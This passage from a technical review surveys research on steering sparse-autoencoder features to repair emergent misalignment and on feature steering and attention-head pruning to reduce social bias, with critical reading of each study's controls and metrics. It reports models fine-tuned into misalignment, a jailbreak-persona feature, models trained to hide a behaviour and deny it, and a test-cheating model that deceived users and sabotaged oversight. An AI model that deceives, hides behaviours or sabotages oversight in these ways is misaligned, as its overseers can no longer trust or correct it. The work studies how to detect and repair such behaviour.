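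Of the 126 chosen features, 25 caused misalignment when turned up in a well-behaved model. The strongest was a Gemma 3 feature that is active when a user tries to talk the assistant into an "uncensored" or "evil" mode. Turning it up made 62.08% of the answers misaligned, compared with 35% after fine-tuning the same model.

For comparison, they steered 50 features per model, drawn at random from the same pool of 200. This is a strict control, because the random features had also shifted during fine-tuning and differed from the chosen ones mainly in their labels. At its best coherent strength, the average random feature made 0.06% of answers misaligned in Gemma 2, 0.06% in Llama and 0.20% in Qwen. The averages for the chosen features were 4.63%, 2.22% and 3.28%. The labels were therefore informative about what a feature does in this comparison, even though four out of five chosen features failed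 and the label of the disclaimer feature in Qwen3-1.7B was misleading. The comparison leaves out Gemma 3, the model with the largest effect.

### Reducing misalignment in the open models

Vetter and colleagues tried to repair the misaligned models by subtracting the features that cause misalignment and, separately, by turning up the features that bad fine-tuning had weakened. Both methods could eliminate most misaligned answers. In the Llama model trained on bad medical advice, turning up a feature labelled "assistant role-claims" cut misaligned answers from 55 of 240 (22.92%) to 4 (1.67%). In Gemma 2, turning up "polite uncertainty markers" cut them from 27.50% to 1.25%. Subtracting a Gemma 2 feature for megalomaniacal declarations did slightly better, leaving one misaligned answer.

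How much misalignment a feature causes was a poor guide to how much subtracting it removes. The table shows two features from each Gemma model. The second column gives the share of misaligned answers that each feature causes when turned up in a well-behaved model. The last three columns give the share that remains after subtracting the feature from models trained on bad medical, legal and security advice.

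| Feature | Causes | Medical | Legal | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Gemma 3, no steering* | – | 35.00% | 25.42% | 27.08% |
| Harmful jailbreak persona | 62.08% | 5.42% | 16.25% | 6.25% |
| AI colonization briefing | 4.38% | 4.17% | 8.75% | 7.08% |
| *Gemma 2, no steering* | – | 27.50% | 16.67% | 18.75% |
| Prescriptive gender morality | 35.00% | 11.67% | 14.58% | 9.58% |
| Megalomaniacal declarations | 35.88% | 0.42% | 0.42% | 0.83% |

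In Gemma 3, the feature for science-fiction scenarios about AI barely causes misalignment, yet subtracting it reduced misalignment in all three fields. The jailbreak feature is about fourteen times as potent at causing misalignment, but subtracting it helped much less in the model trained on legal advice. Likewise, in Qwen's legal model, subtracting the feature that causes the most misalignment, which concerns ends justifying means, lowered the misalignment rate only from 21.25% to 17.92%. Subtracting a weaker feature for sarcastic praise lowered it to 5.00%.

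The evidence from Gemma 2 is less clear than Vetter and colleagues suggest. They call the gender-morality feature the model's strongest and point out that subtracting it fails to repair the model. But their appendix gives a slightly higher figure for the megalomania feature, and subtracting that feature repairs the model almost completely. To explain the mismatch, they propose that subtraction works best when the feature drives misalignment in the same way as the fine-tuning did. That seems reasonable, but they didn't test it separately.

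Developers therefore have to test candidate features on the misaligned model itself, and ideally on several such models, because the harm a feature does when turned up doesn't tell them whether steering it will repair the model.

Vetter and colleagues write that neither strategy reduces incoherence, and they take this as a sign that steering acts on misalignment specifically. In their detailed results, however, incoherence rose in some runs and fell in others. In the Gemma 3 model trained on bad security advice, subtracting the science-fiction feature lowered misaligned answers from 27.08% to 7.08% but raised incoherent ones from 3.75% to 10.00%. Their scoring cannot count an incoherent answer as misaligned, so the rise in incoherence could account for about 6 of the 20 points by which misalignment fell.

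There are other reasons to read the largest reductions as best cases. For each feature, the researchers report the strength that gave the lowest misalignment within the limit on incoherence, measured on the same 240 answers, and they trained each model with only one random seed. They also used random features as a control only for causing misalignment, not for repairing it, so the experiment can't show how much of the repair would have come from strong steering with any feature. The scores are also hard to interpret for a feature such as "polite uncertainty markers", because a judge may rate more polite and hesitant answers as better aligned even if the advice has changed less than the tone.

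### An honesty direction found without an SAE

Useful directions can also be found without an SAE. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) found a direction for honesty in Llama-3.3-70B using only 50 scenarios. In each scenario, the model had made a mistake in an earlier session and a user asked about it. They instructed the model to be truthful in one system prompt and to deflect in another. They then averaged the activations over each response, trained a simple classifier to tell honest responses from dishonest ones, and used its weights as the direction.

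They then steered only the tokens that looked dishonest. Let $\hat v$ be the honesty direction, scaled to length 1, and let ρ be a token's position along it. The classifier puts the boundary between dishonest and honest at *m*. Tokens above the boundary stay as they are. For tokens below it, one variant moves the token to a fixed target *s* and the other pushes it across the boundary in proportion to how far below it was:

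$$h' = h + (s - \rho)\,\hat v \qquad \text{or} \qquad h' = h + 2\alpha(m - \rho)\,\hat v$$

With α = 1, the second variant reflects tokens across the boundary, so a token one unit below the boundary ends up one unit above it. Herbster and colleagues used α = 4, which moves the same token to seven units above it.

A copy of Llama-3.3-70B fine-tuned on risky financial advice gave misaligned answers 40.7% of the time. Steering to a fixed target lowered the rate to 24.2%, and the mirror variant lowered it to 20.8%. The steering direction came from the original model, before this fine-tuning. This is an advantage over model diffing, where the search can't begin without an example of the misaligned model.

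Steering restored honesty much more fully than general alignment. On MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, the model scored 56.3% before the fine-tuning that misaligned it and 46.2% afterward. The two steered versions scored 79.4% and 74.6%. A model can be very honest and still give harmful advice, which may explain why at least a fifth of the answers stayed misaligned.

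Steering to a fixed target also lowered the original Llama model's accuracy on MMLU from 82.2% to 65.8%, because many neutral tokens fall on the dishonest side of the boundary and the method moves them unnecessarily. The mirror variant moves such tokens less if they are close to the boundary. It lowered accuracy by only about 3 points and left fewer misaligned answers than steering to a fixed target.

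These reductions are smaller than the best ones from Bonn, but the experiments differ too much to show that directions found without an SAE work less well. Herbster and colleagues chose the layer and strength on a different task, in which system prompts told the model to lie, and then used the same settings on the misaligned model. Vetter and colleagues tried several strengths on the models they were repairing and reported the best, and their headline results come from the best of many features.

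### Matched random controls

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, adds a control that the repairs described so far lack. Like Herbster and colleagues, he did not use an SAE. He had Qwen2.5-14B read the same response twice, once after a system prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful. Because the words were identical, the difference in the residual stream reflected who the model had been told was speaking. From many such differences, he extracted the four main directions for each of four subjects. The sets for different subjects overlapped about 657 times as much as random ones would, so he treated them as one shared "persona subspace", which he fixed before testing any misaligned model.

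To remove the subspace, he deleted the part of the residual stream that lies in it. If the columns of *U* are the subspace's directions, at right angles and of length 1, the operation is

$$h' = h - UU^\top h$$

Deleting these four directions from an already misaligned model while it generated text removed 36.0% of the misalignment (95% confidence interval 16.6% to 51.9%). Deleting a random subspace of the same size at the same layers made misalignment 1.6% worse, so the reduction depended on which directions were deleted.

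Nadaf acknowledges that the control matches the number of directions, the layers and the operation, but not how much of the model's activity lies along those directions. The residual stream in this model has 5,120 dimensions, so a random four-dimensional subspace holds on average less than a tenth of a percent of a vector's squared length. If the persona subspace holds much more, removing it disturbs the model more, and some of the effect could come from the size of that disturbance. He did not run a control matched for the amount of activity removed.

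He also tested the reverse by adding the persona subspace to the original model. As many as 45.4% of its answers became misaligned, while at least 98% stayed coherent. Adding a random vector of the same length caused no misalignment at any strength in the same range.

*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports a similar result in Qwen2.5-32B. Deleting the misaligned model's own persona direction cut its misaligned answers from 21% to 10%. Drake and Eberstadt also took a direction from one model and added it to another that shared only its pretraining. This raised misalignment to 2.83%, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. The effect is real but small, and even adding a random direction can do some harm.

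Deleting a direction is a weaker operation than subtracting a feature. If a token has a value of 3 along some direction, deletion brings it to 0, whereas subtracting 10 takes it to −7, towards the opposite trait. This may partly explain why Nadaf removed only about a third of the misalignment and Vetter and colleagues sometimes removed over nine-tenths. Selection probably also contributed, since Nadaf fixed his subspace in advance and Vetter and colleagues searched for the features that worked best. Running both operations on the same model with the same controls would show how much each factor contributes.

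### Whether the repair lasts

A steered model becomes misaligned again when someone runs it without the intervention. Nadaf tried three ways to make the repair permanent by editing the weights, and all three failed. One was to delete the part of the fine-tuning's weight change that lies in the persona subspace, but that part was only 0.3% of the change, and deleting it did not reduce misalignment. Another was to remove the subspace from the matrices that write to the residual stream. He then tested whether the disposition was gone by adding the persona direction back in small doses, and misalignment returned at the same dose as in the unedited model.

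A prompt designed as a trigger also increased the edited model's preference for misaligned answers. These tests measured the probability the model assigned to prewritten good and bad answers, not the quality of text it wrote, so they are weaker evidence about its behaviour. They also cover only one way of translating the persona subspace into weights. Still, they show why a low misalignment rate on a standard set of questions does not establish that a repair has worked.

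Fine-tuning on good examples changes the weights, so its effects might last longer. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tested this by training Qwen2.5-14B on bad financial advice, then on good advice, then on bad advice again. About 40 good examples were enough to sharply reduce misalignment, and the repaired model then seemed immune to the second round of bad advice. But the good answers in their data were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the repaired model became misaligned again.

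In their abstract, they go further and say that rapid realignment itself largely disappears once length is controlled. Their results support the narrower conclusion, since the model still realigned soon after the data changed. Nadaf reads the study in the same way. The 120 good examples in the repair by Wang and colleagues may therefore well fix a model, but they should not be expected to protect it from later bad data.

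Steering a model during training can increase misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on bad medical advice while steering it away from the persona direction, and misaligned answers rose from about 19% to 28%. In the 7-billion-parameter version, they rose from about 24% to 50%. Steering with matched random directions did not raise the rate at either size, and the pattern held across three training runs per size. Nadaf, by contrast, deleted his subspace throughout fine-tuning and reduced misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while deleting a random subspace left it at 27.5%. His model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained on, so it may have lost the ability to play a bad character at all.

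One possible explanation for the different outcomes is that subtracting the feature pushes the model past neutral, and the model learns during training to counteract this, whereas deleting the feature leaves nothing to counteract. Whatever the reason, subtracting a feature may be unsafe during training even if it reduces misalignment in a finished model.

### Known, deliberate and easy to grade

Wang and colleagues describe their study as a relatively easy case. They already knew what the misbehaviour was, and had prompts that reliably produced it and a grader that could recognise it. The fine-tuning was short and narrow, so the features behind the misbehaviour were likely to be among those that changed most. A developer who suspects that something is wrong with a new model, but doesn't know what, would have none of these advantages.

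They tested how much the search depends on knowing which misbehaviour to look for. They replaced the 44 revealing prompts with 100 examples from each set of training data and ranked the features again. The toxic persona feature came 58th and the three main sarcasm features also made the top 100, so somebody reading through the labels could have spotted them. However, two of the ten original features dropped out of the top 1,000. Researchers also need a test for the misbehaviour to carry out the steering steps, which were needed to tell effective features from merely active ones.

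The team also fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code that cheats on its tests. The resulting model scored 0% on the main misalignment evaluation, but separate tests showed that it was more likely to deceive users about tools it did not have and to sabotage oversight. Its toxic persona feature was also more active than in a comparison model that had not learned to cheat, so the feature was a warning sign of problems that the main evaluation missed. The team did not report using the feature to repair the cheating model.

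It is also unclear how often emergent misalignment arises by accident. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activate the harmful features, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written texts did not produce coherent misalignment; the highest rate was 4.58%, in a model that gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. Wang and colleagues likewise found less than 1% misalignment after training the standard GPT-4o on human-written data, once they excluded models that had become incoherent. But when Vetter and colleagues trained Gemma 3 on new questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the same web documents, 10.42% of its answers were misaligned, with little incoherence. So far, the clearest successes of feature steering are against misalignment that researchers created with text written by other models.

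*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) introduces a benchmark that gives separate scores for general ability and for each of eight kinds of misbehaviour. It finds that models with similar overall rates of misbehaviour can misbehave in very different ways, and that the overall rate can be low even when one behaviour has changed a lot. The overall rate also depends on the judge, the threshold and the questions, and a loss of ability can be miscounted as a change in behaviour. The percentages from OpenAI, Bonn and the other groups are therefore not comparable, and a fall from 23% to 2% on eight questions does not mean that nine-tenths of all the misbehaviour has gone.

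Steering may be more useful for examining models than for repairing them. Herbster and colleagues tried their honesty direction on AuditBench, a set of models that researchers have trained to have a hidden behaviour and to deny it when asked. An AI investigator tried to identify the hidden behaviour. It succeeded about 42% to 44% of the time without steering, and 83% to 91% of the time when it could question a version of the model steered towards honesty. The hidden behaviours were again trained in deliberately, but the investigator did not know them in advance. For this use, the steered model only needs to be good at answering questions about itself.

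None of these studies deployed a steered model to make it safer. Golden Gate Claude was released to the public, but only to demonstrate what a feature can do. GPT-4o is the only commercial model in this group of experiments. The others are open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, so the earlier caution about frontier models applies here too.

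## Experiments that steer sparse features to reduce social bias

Researchers trying to reduce social bias have chosen features whose labels mention bias or fairness, or features that tend to be active when the model answers correctly. They can't find the features behind the bias by comparing the model with an unbiased earlier version, because the model learned stereotypes from its original training text. Such a comparison is possible for emergent misalignment, because researchers create it on purpose and have the model from before and after.

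### Anthropic's study of Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic ran the first quantitative test of this idea in October 2024, using Claude 3 Sonnet. That model is now several generations out of date, but later experiments have mostly used open models with 14 billion parameters or fewer.

The team picked 29 of the 34 million features in its SAE. Most had labels about discrimination, neutrality or politics, but some were for refusal, agreement and Asian food. They steered with each feature at nine strengths between −20 and 20, a range they call arbitrary. They measured bias with BBQ and a set of model-written multiple-choice questions about abortion and immigration. They measured general ability with MMLU and PubMedQA, a test of biomedical knowledge.

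General ability held up at steering strengths between −5 and 5. Outside that range, which was similar for all 29 features, accuracy dropped sharply. In the *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"*, Durmus and colleagues (2024) illustrate the decline by asking the model to complete a sentence about asking a nurse a question while they turned up a feature labelled "gender bias awareness". Without steering, the model offered several endings, some with "he" and some with "she". At a strength of 5, it wrote "she" and added a comment about the history of nursing. At 12, it ignored the request and talked about men in elementary teaching.

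Within the safe range, steering either of two features lowered the bias score in all nine BBQ categories. Turning the "multiple perspectives" feature up from 0 to 5 cut age bias by 17%, disability bias by 7% and overall bias by about 3%, with no loss of accuracy on BBQ. Steering the other feature, "neutrality and impartiality", made the model slightly less accurate.

Other features had effects that their labels did not suggest. Moving the "gender bias awareness" feature from −5 to 5 raised gender bias by 10% and age bias by 13%. This range is twice as wide as in the 0-to-5 comparison, so the sizes of the gains and losses are not directly comparable. A "pro-life" feature raised anti-abortion answers by 50%, but it also raised anti-immigration answers by 21.6%. A feature about immigrants taking jobs changed anti-immigration answers by only 3.9%.

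Anthropic acknowledged the study's limits. The team estimated the model's answers from only 10 samples per question, so a change as small as 3% is hard to tell from noise. All the tests were multiple choice, so they provide little evidence about bias in longer writing. The team also applied the steering to the user's text, which may have changed how the model processed the question as well as how it answered. The study had no matched random control, so it is unclear how much any strong steering would have changed the scores.

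### Why a label may not predict an effect

A feature's label describes when the feature is active, but steering adds its decoder vector, whose effect depends on how later layers process it. Turning up a feature that is active in discussions of gender bias may only make gender more prominent. Anthropic suggests that steering with its "gender bias awareness" feature may have made the model overemphasise gender, which the test scored as bias.

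Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured the input and output roles of features separately in Gemma 2 models, using the words that each feature's direction most directly promotes. A feature gets a high input score if it is active on those words, and a high output score if steering with it makes the model produce them. Features with high output scores steered much better, while those with high input scores worked relatively poorly, even when they looked relevant to the concept.

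The gap also appears in bias experiments. Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs*, searched for features using a multilingual version of BBQ. One of its questions describes a grandfather and grandson trying to book a cab by phone and asks which of them was uncomfortable with the phone. They kept the features whose activity differed most between the stereotyped answer (the grandfather) and the alternative. Judged by their published descriptions, these features looked well chosen, since 123 of the 139 that had a description matched the social category in which the search had found them.

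The researchers then set features to zero one at a time and measured bias on SHADES, a separate benchmark, in English, Spanish and Dutch. They repeated this with four SAE collections. In the table, a "case" is one feature tested on one type of bias, and a negative change means less bias.

| SAE collection | Model | Average change in bias | Cases where bias fell | Cases with a significant fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
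| Llama Scope | Llama-3.1-8B | −0.055 | 62.5% | 9.6% |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 9B | −0.016 | 58.1% | 3.1% |
| Qwen-Multi | Qwen3-8B | −0.0008 | 50.6% | 4.3% |
| Llama-Multi | Llama-3.1-8B | +0.0002 | 43.4% | 1.8% |

At the usual 5% threshold, about 2.5% of cases would show a significant fall by chance, and only Llama Scope is well above that rate. Llama-Multi comes from the same language model but shows no average effect, so the result depends on how the SAE divides up the model's activations as well as on the model itself.

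Even the direction of the effect varied. Removing features linked to disability increased bias by 0.280 on average with Llama Scope but reduced it by 0.090 with Gemma Scope. None of the features had a stable effect across social categories. A feature that is more active on a stereotyped answer may promote the stereotype or help the model detect and avoid it.

### Bias scores that fall because the model answers less

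Each BBQ question has two versions. In the ambiguous version, the text doesn't give enough information to answer the question, so the correct answer is "unknown". The other version adds a sentence with the missing information, for example that the grandson was struggling with the app, so "unknown" is wrong.

Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Scores*, point out that the bias score for ambiguous questions mixes two quantities:

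$$s_{\text{amb}} = c\,(2p - 1)$$

Here *c* is the share of questions on which the model names somebody instead of answering "unknown", and *p* is the share of those answers that fit the stereotype. A model that names somebody 80% of the time and follows the stereotype in 60% of those answers scores 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. If steering makes it name somebody only 20% of the time, the score falls to 0.04, even though 60% of the answers that name somebody still follow the stereotype.

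Li and colleagues tested how often this happens, using the average difference in activations between stereotyped and non-stereotyped answers rather than SAE features. They removed that direction from the residual stream. In Qwen2.5-7B, the bias score for ambiguous questions fell in all 11 categories. The score for questions with a settled answer, which leaves out "unknown" responses, fell in only eight. In four of those eight, the score was already slightly below zero, so the drop increased a bias against the stereotype.

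The ambiguous score can hide a change for the worse, as it did in the religion category. The score barely changed, from 0.075 to 0.072, but the share of questions on which the model named somebody fell from 84.5% to 48.5%. Dividing the score by that share gives a lean towards the stereotype (2*p* − 1) of 0.089 before steering and 0.148 after. In a check on 1,500 questions with a settled answer, steering also switched 20.8% of the responses to "unknown", which is always wrong for those questions.

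Of the 99 configurations that Li and colleagues examined, only 17% owed more than half of their improvement to answering less often, and 11% owed all of it. In Llama-3.2-3B, the response rate hardly changed, and the score for settled questions fell in all six categories tested. The same kind of steering can thus make one model answer less often and change which answers another gives.

Anthropic reported bias scores and accuracy but not how often Claude 3 Sonnet answered "unknown". Steering with a neutrality feature could plausibly make the model choose that answer more often, which would fit the slight loss of accuracy. The "multiple perspectives" feature caused no such loss, but it could still have increased "unknown" answers if the accuracy figure covers both versions of BBQ, because the extra answers would raise accuracy on one version and lower it on the other.

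### Choosing features by correct answers

Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2026), in *CorrSteer*, choose features without reading labels. They run the model on up to 4,000 training questions and record which SAE features are active as it generates its answers. For each feature *i* they compute the correlation between its activation $z_i$ and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

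$$r_i = \frac{\text{Cov}(z_i, y)}{\sqrt{\text{Var}(z_i)\,\text{Var}(y)}}$$

The method selects the feature with the highest positive correlation in each layer except the first. It sets the steering strength to the feature's average activation on correctly answered questions, which keeps steering close to the feature's natural range. A pruned version tests each feature on separate validation questions and keeps only those that improve accuracy. For Gemma 2 2B on BBQ, it kept 7 of 25 features. Steering begins at the last token of the prompt, so it leaves nearly all of the user's text unaffected and avoids one of the problems in Anthropic's study.

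On ambiguous BBQ questions, the pruned version raised accuracy from 59.5% to 66.0% in Gemma 2 2B and from 84.0% to 87.1% in Llama-3.1-8B. On questions with a settled answer, the gains were much smaller, from 75.4% to 76.5% in Gemma and from 90.1% to 90.3% in Llama. These accuracy figures don't show whether the remaining mistakes became less stereotyped. Cho and colleagues note that steering helped the models keep to the required answer format, which can raise accuracy without any change in bias.

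The measure of side effects is the share of changed answers that become wrong. For Gemma on ambiguous questions, this share was zero, with about 1,589 answers corrected. The right answer to every ambiguous question is "unknown", so steering that pushes answers towards "unknown" could not make any of them wrong. Such steering can make right answers wrong on unambiguous questions, where 164 of Llama's answers became right and 111 became wrong.

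A transfer test gives better evidence that the method does more than make Gemma answer "unknown" indiscriminately, which would have lowered accuracy on settled questions. Features chosen on ambiguous questions, one per layer without pruning, raised that accuracy slightly, from 75.4% to 76.1%. However, features chosen on MMLU, a benchmark unrelated to bias, raised accuracy on ambiguous questions more than features chosen on those questions did (64.0% against 62.1%), while lowering accuracy on settled questions to 74.6%. Some of the apparent reduction in bias therefore probably comes from a general improvement at multiple-choice tests, or from choosing "unknown" more often.

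In Llama, one of the chosen features had a label about neutrality and balance, much like the features that worked in Claude 3 Sonnet. In Gemma, the features chosen for ambiguous questions had labels about return statements in code, punctuation and respiratory medicine. The one with the highest correlation, 0.554, had a label about scientific research. The Gemma labels may describe the features' effects badly. They also make it hard for a developer to check what the steering is doing, although Cho and colleagues present interpretability as an advantage of the method.

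Turning features down was much riskier. When Cho and colleagues subtracted the feature most strongly associated with wrong answers in each layer, Gemma's accuracy on settled questions fell from 75.4% to 12.2%. They argue that many of these features are inactive when the model answers correctly, so subtracting them adds noise instead of removing a cause of error.

They also used correlation to find bias features in GPT-2, a much older model, and had a classifier rate the results. Steering raised the fairness score in all six social categories, for instance from 0.177 to 0.616 for gender. An attacker could amplify bias by reversing the labels used for selection, but this experiment shows a much smaller effect than they warn of. Their warning that bias could rise in every category, from 0.177 to 0.922 for gender, mistakenly uses the fairness score before mitigation as the starting point. In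 the amplification test, the gender bias score started at 0.897, and bias did not rise in three of the six categories.

A gain on BBQ may also fail to carry over to other tests of bias. In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues made steering vectors without an SAE and tuned them on BBQ. The average improvement was 12.8% on BBQ, 8.3% on the CLEAR-Bias benchmark and only 1% on StereoSet, in which a model chooses between stereotyped, anti-stereotyped and unrelated text.

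### Steering models after fine-tuning

Steering may also work differently after a model has been fine-tuned into an assistant. In *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, a 2025 ICML workshop paper, Raedler, Li and colleagues compared steering in pretrained and fine-tuned models. Steering suppressed stereotyped answers in pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated answers in fine-tuned ones. They warn that an aggregate score can hide this difference. They hypothesise that fine-tuning compresses the model's activations into fewer directions, so that steering against stereotypes also affects other behaviour.

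The finding matters because most people use fine-tuned models, but it may not apply to all such models. When Li and colleagues steered instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models on StereoSet, the benchmark's measure of preference for related over unrelated text changed by at most 0.016. Raedler and colleagues also define steering as any change to activations at inference, so their result suggests that steering SAE features could cause the same problem, but doesn't test this directly.

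In some cases researchers cannot find a feature to steer. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave Gemma 3 12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that were identical except for names associated with Black or White Americans. The model approved both groups at similar rates. Yet they could reverse nearly all decisions in some conditions by adding 5 to 40 times the average difference between the groups' activations to the residual stream. This shows that the information about race can affect decisions, but the changes were too large to show whether it normally does.

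They then used an SAE to look for the source of the difference but could not trace it to specific features. They conclude that the information is spread over many directions. If so, turning one feature up or down would leave much of it in place, and a test of the model's answers would have shown no bias to remove.

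## Experiments that remove attention heads to reduce social bias

Pruning attention heads doesn't require a sparse autoencoder or labels for what each component represents. An experimenter can switch off some heads, measure the model's bias again and keep the change if the score has improved. Which heads are removed therefore depends heavily on how bias is scored. FASP and its successor, Attention Pruning, both use a score based on the HolisticBias prompts.

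### Measuring unequal toxicity

HolisticBias contains about 566,000 short prompts that mention somebody's identity, such as "I'm a trans girl." They cover 13 kinds of social bias, each with its own subgroups. The five gender subgroups are binary, cisgender, non-binary or gender-nonconforming, queer and transgender. The model continues each prompt, and a classifier trained on toxic online comments rates the continuation from 0 to 1.

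The bias score, as Dasu and colleagues define it, adds up how far each subgroup's toxicity lies from the average:

$$\text{bias} = \sum_g |\bar T - T_g|$$

Here $T_g$ is the average toxicity of the continuations for subgroup *g*, and $\bar T$ is the average of $T_g$ over all subgroups. Suppose three subgroups have toxicities of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30. The average is 0.20, the distances from it are 0.10, 0 and 0.10, and the score is 0.20. If an intervention changes all three toxicities to 0.25, the score drops to 0 even though average toxicity has risen to 0.25.

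The score can also fall because the model's text becomes less toxic about every group. Halving the three original toxicities halves the score to 0.10, although text about the third group is still three times as toxic as text about the first. Because the score is a sum, categories with more subgroups tend to have higher scores. A gender score of 0.40, which is typical of the unpruned models in these experiments, means that the toxicities of the five subgroups differ from their mean by 0.08 on average.

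### Scoring heads one at a time

Zayed, Mordido and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness-Aware Structured Pruning in Transformers*, introduced FASP. It removes each head *h* on its own and records two changes:

$$z_{\text{bias}}(h) = \text{bias}_{\text{all heads}} - \text{bias}_{\text{without } h}, \qquad z_{\text{ppl}}(h) = \text{ppl}_{\text{all heads}} - \text{ppl}_{\text{without } h}$$

A positive $z_{\text{bias}}$ means removing the head lowers bias. A strongly negative $z_{\text{ppl}}$ means removing it makes the model much worse at predicting ordinary text. FASP first protects the fraction γ of heads whose removal raises perplexity most. It then ranks the remaining heads by $z_{\text{bias}}$ and prunes those with the highest scores, up to a fraction α of all heads. In GPT-2, which has 144 heads, γ = 0.3 protects about 43, and α = 0.2 removes about 29 of the others.

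Zayed and colleagues tested FASP on six models, from DistilGPT-2 to Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. It reduced gender bias by between 8% (Llama 2) and 39.5% (the smaller of two GPT-Neo models). Protecting 30% of the heads from pruning worked best in five of the six models. When they ranked heads by bias alone, bias usually fell further, but perplexity often rose beyond an acceptable level. Ranking by perplexity alone preserved the models' language ability but did not consistently reduce bias.

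Their formula for the score differs slightly from the one above. They compare the subgroups on each prompt and then average over prompts, whereas Dasu and colleagues average over prompts first. If a model is more toxic about one group on some prompts and about another group on others, these differences can cancel in Dasu and colleagues' later formula but not in this one. The percentages in the two papers are therefore not directly comparable.

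### Why the scores of single heads can mislead

Suppose heads A and B each add 0.10 to the toxicity of text about group 1 and do not affect text about group 2.

| Heads removed | Toxicity, group 1 | Toxicity, group 2 | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| A | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| A and B | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

Each head has a $z_{\text{bias}}$ of 0.10, so FASP would rank both near the top for removal. But removing both brings the score back to 0.10, with group 2 now getting the more toxic text. The single-head scores are misleading even though the heads' effects on toxicity add up exactly in this example, because the bias score doesn't include the direction of a difference.

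In a real transformer, the effects of removing heads often do not add up either, because other components can compensate for a missing head. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found partial compensation for many heads in later layers. Two heads that do the same useful job may therefore each have a $z_{\text{ppl}}$ close to zero. FASP would then protect neither and might prune both.

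Zayed and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of removing several heads is not the sum of their separate effects. They defend testing heads one at a time as a practical simplification. It also greatly reduces computation, since a model with *N* heads needs only *N* tests, or 1,024 for Llama 2.

### Searching for a set of heads

Attention Pruning, which Dasu and colleagues presented at the software engineering conference ICSE in April 2026, scores whole sets of heads instead. It can keep or prune each head, so a model with *N* heads has $2^N$ possible versions, or $2^{1024}$ for Llama 2. Measuring the bias and perplexity of one version took about 13 minutes on one GPU, so testing every version is impossible.

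The method searches by simulated annealing, which makes small random changes and sometimes accepts a change for the worse so as not to get stuck. It minimises a cost that combines the two measures:

$$\text{cost}(s) = \epsilon \cdot \text{bias}(s) + (1 - \epsilon) \cdot \text{ppl}(s)$$

In this formula *s* is the set of pruned heads, and ε, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight bias gets. The search works as follows:

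1. Start from a random set of heads, within fixed limits on how many to prune.
2. Choose one head at random and switch it from kept to pruned or the other way round.
3. If the cost falls, accept the change. If the cost rises by ΔE, accept it with probability $e^{-\Delta E/T}$.
4. Lower the "temperature" *T* slightly and repeat until the time runs out, keeping a record of the best set so far.

Suppose the current set has a bias of 0.40 and a perplexity of 0.30, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and that pruning one more head would change these to 0.38 and 0.34. With ε = 0.5, the cost rises from 0.35 to 0.36. The method accepts this change 61% of the time early in the search, when *T* is perhaps 0.02, but less than 1% of the time once *T* has dropped to 0.002. With ε = 0.8, the same change lowers the cost from 0.380 to 0.372, and the method always accepts it.

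At 13 minutes per set, the search could try only about five sets an hour. Dasu and colleagues therefore trained two small neural networks for each language model, one to predict bias and the other to predict perplexity. The input is a list of zeros and ones that marks which heads are missing. For Llama 2, the networks have two hidden layers of 256 and 128 units and take about 0.34 milliseconds per set. At that speed, a three-hour search covers about 32 million sets.

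The team trained these surrogate networks on measurements of models with randomly pruned heads. For Llama 2, collecting about 27,000 measurements and training the surrogates took about 1,900 GPU-hours. FASP's 1,024 single-head tests, at 13 minutes each, would take about 220 GPU-hours. Some of the randomly pruned models had extreme perplexities, up to about 1.3 trillion for one GPT-Neo model. The team capped the values before rescaling them because otherwise perplexities of 37 and 45 would look identical.

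The surrogates' predictions are fairly rough. For bias in Llama 2, the mean squared error was 0.0046, a typical error of about 0.07, while the eventual improvement was only 0.084. Part of the error probably comes from noise in the measurements. To save time, the team measured bias on only 10% to 20% of the 10,268 validation prompts about gender. Only 2.7% of those prompts concern the binary subgroup, so its toxicity was estimated from a few dozen texts at most, yet it counts as much in the score as any other subgroup's.

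These errors do not distort the final results, which Dasu and colleagues measured on the pruned language model itself, but they can lead the search to a poor set of heads. In Llama 2, a search that minimised only predicted bias found a set with a measured bias of 0.370, while a search that also considered perplexity found one with 0.317. If the surrogate had been accurate, the search that minimised only bias would not have found the more biased set.

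### Results on six models

Dasu and colleagues reran FASP for comparison and pruned heads at random. Each cell in the table gives gender bias, then perplexity. The last column gives the change under Attention Pruning relative to the unpruned model.

| Model | Unpruned | Attention Pruning | FASP | Random pruning | Change in bias / perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 | 0.428 / 65.3 | 0.288 / 74.9 | 0.310 / 78.2 | 0.333 / 100.7 | −33% / +15% |
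| GPT-2 | 0.402 / 43.6 | 0.255 / 52.1 | 0.270 / 58.1 | 0.292 / 56.3 | −37% / +19% |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 0.399 / 35.6 | 0.241 / 41.9 | 0.221 / 47.2 | 0.168 / 54 million | −40% / +18% |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 0.435 / 17.4 | 0.285 / 18.5 | 0.339 / 19.4 | 0.406 / 17.4 | −34% / +6% |
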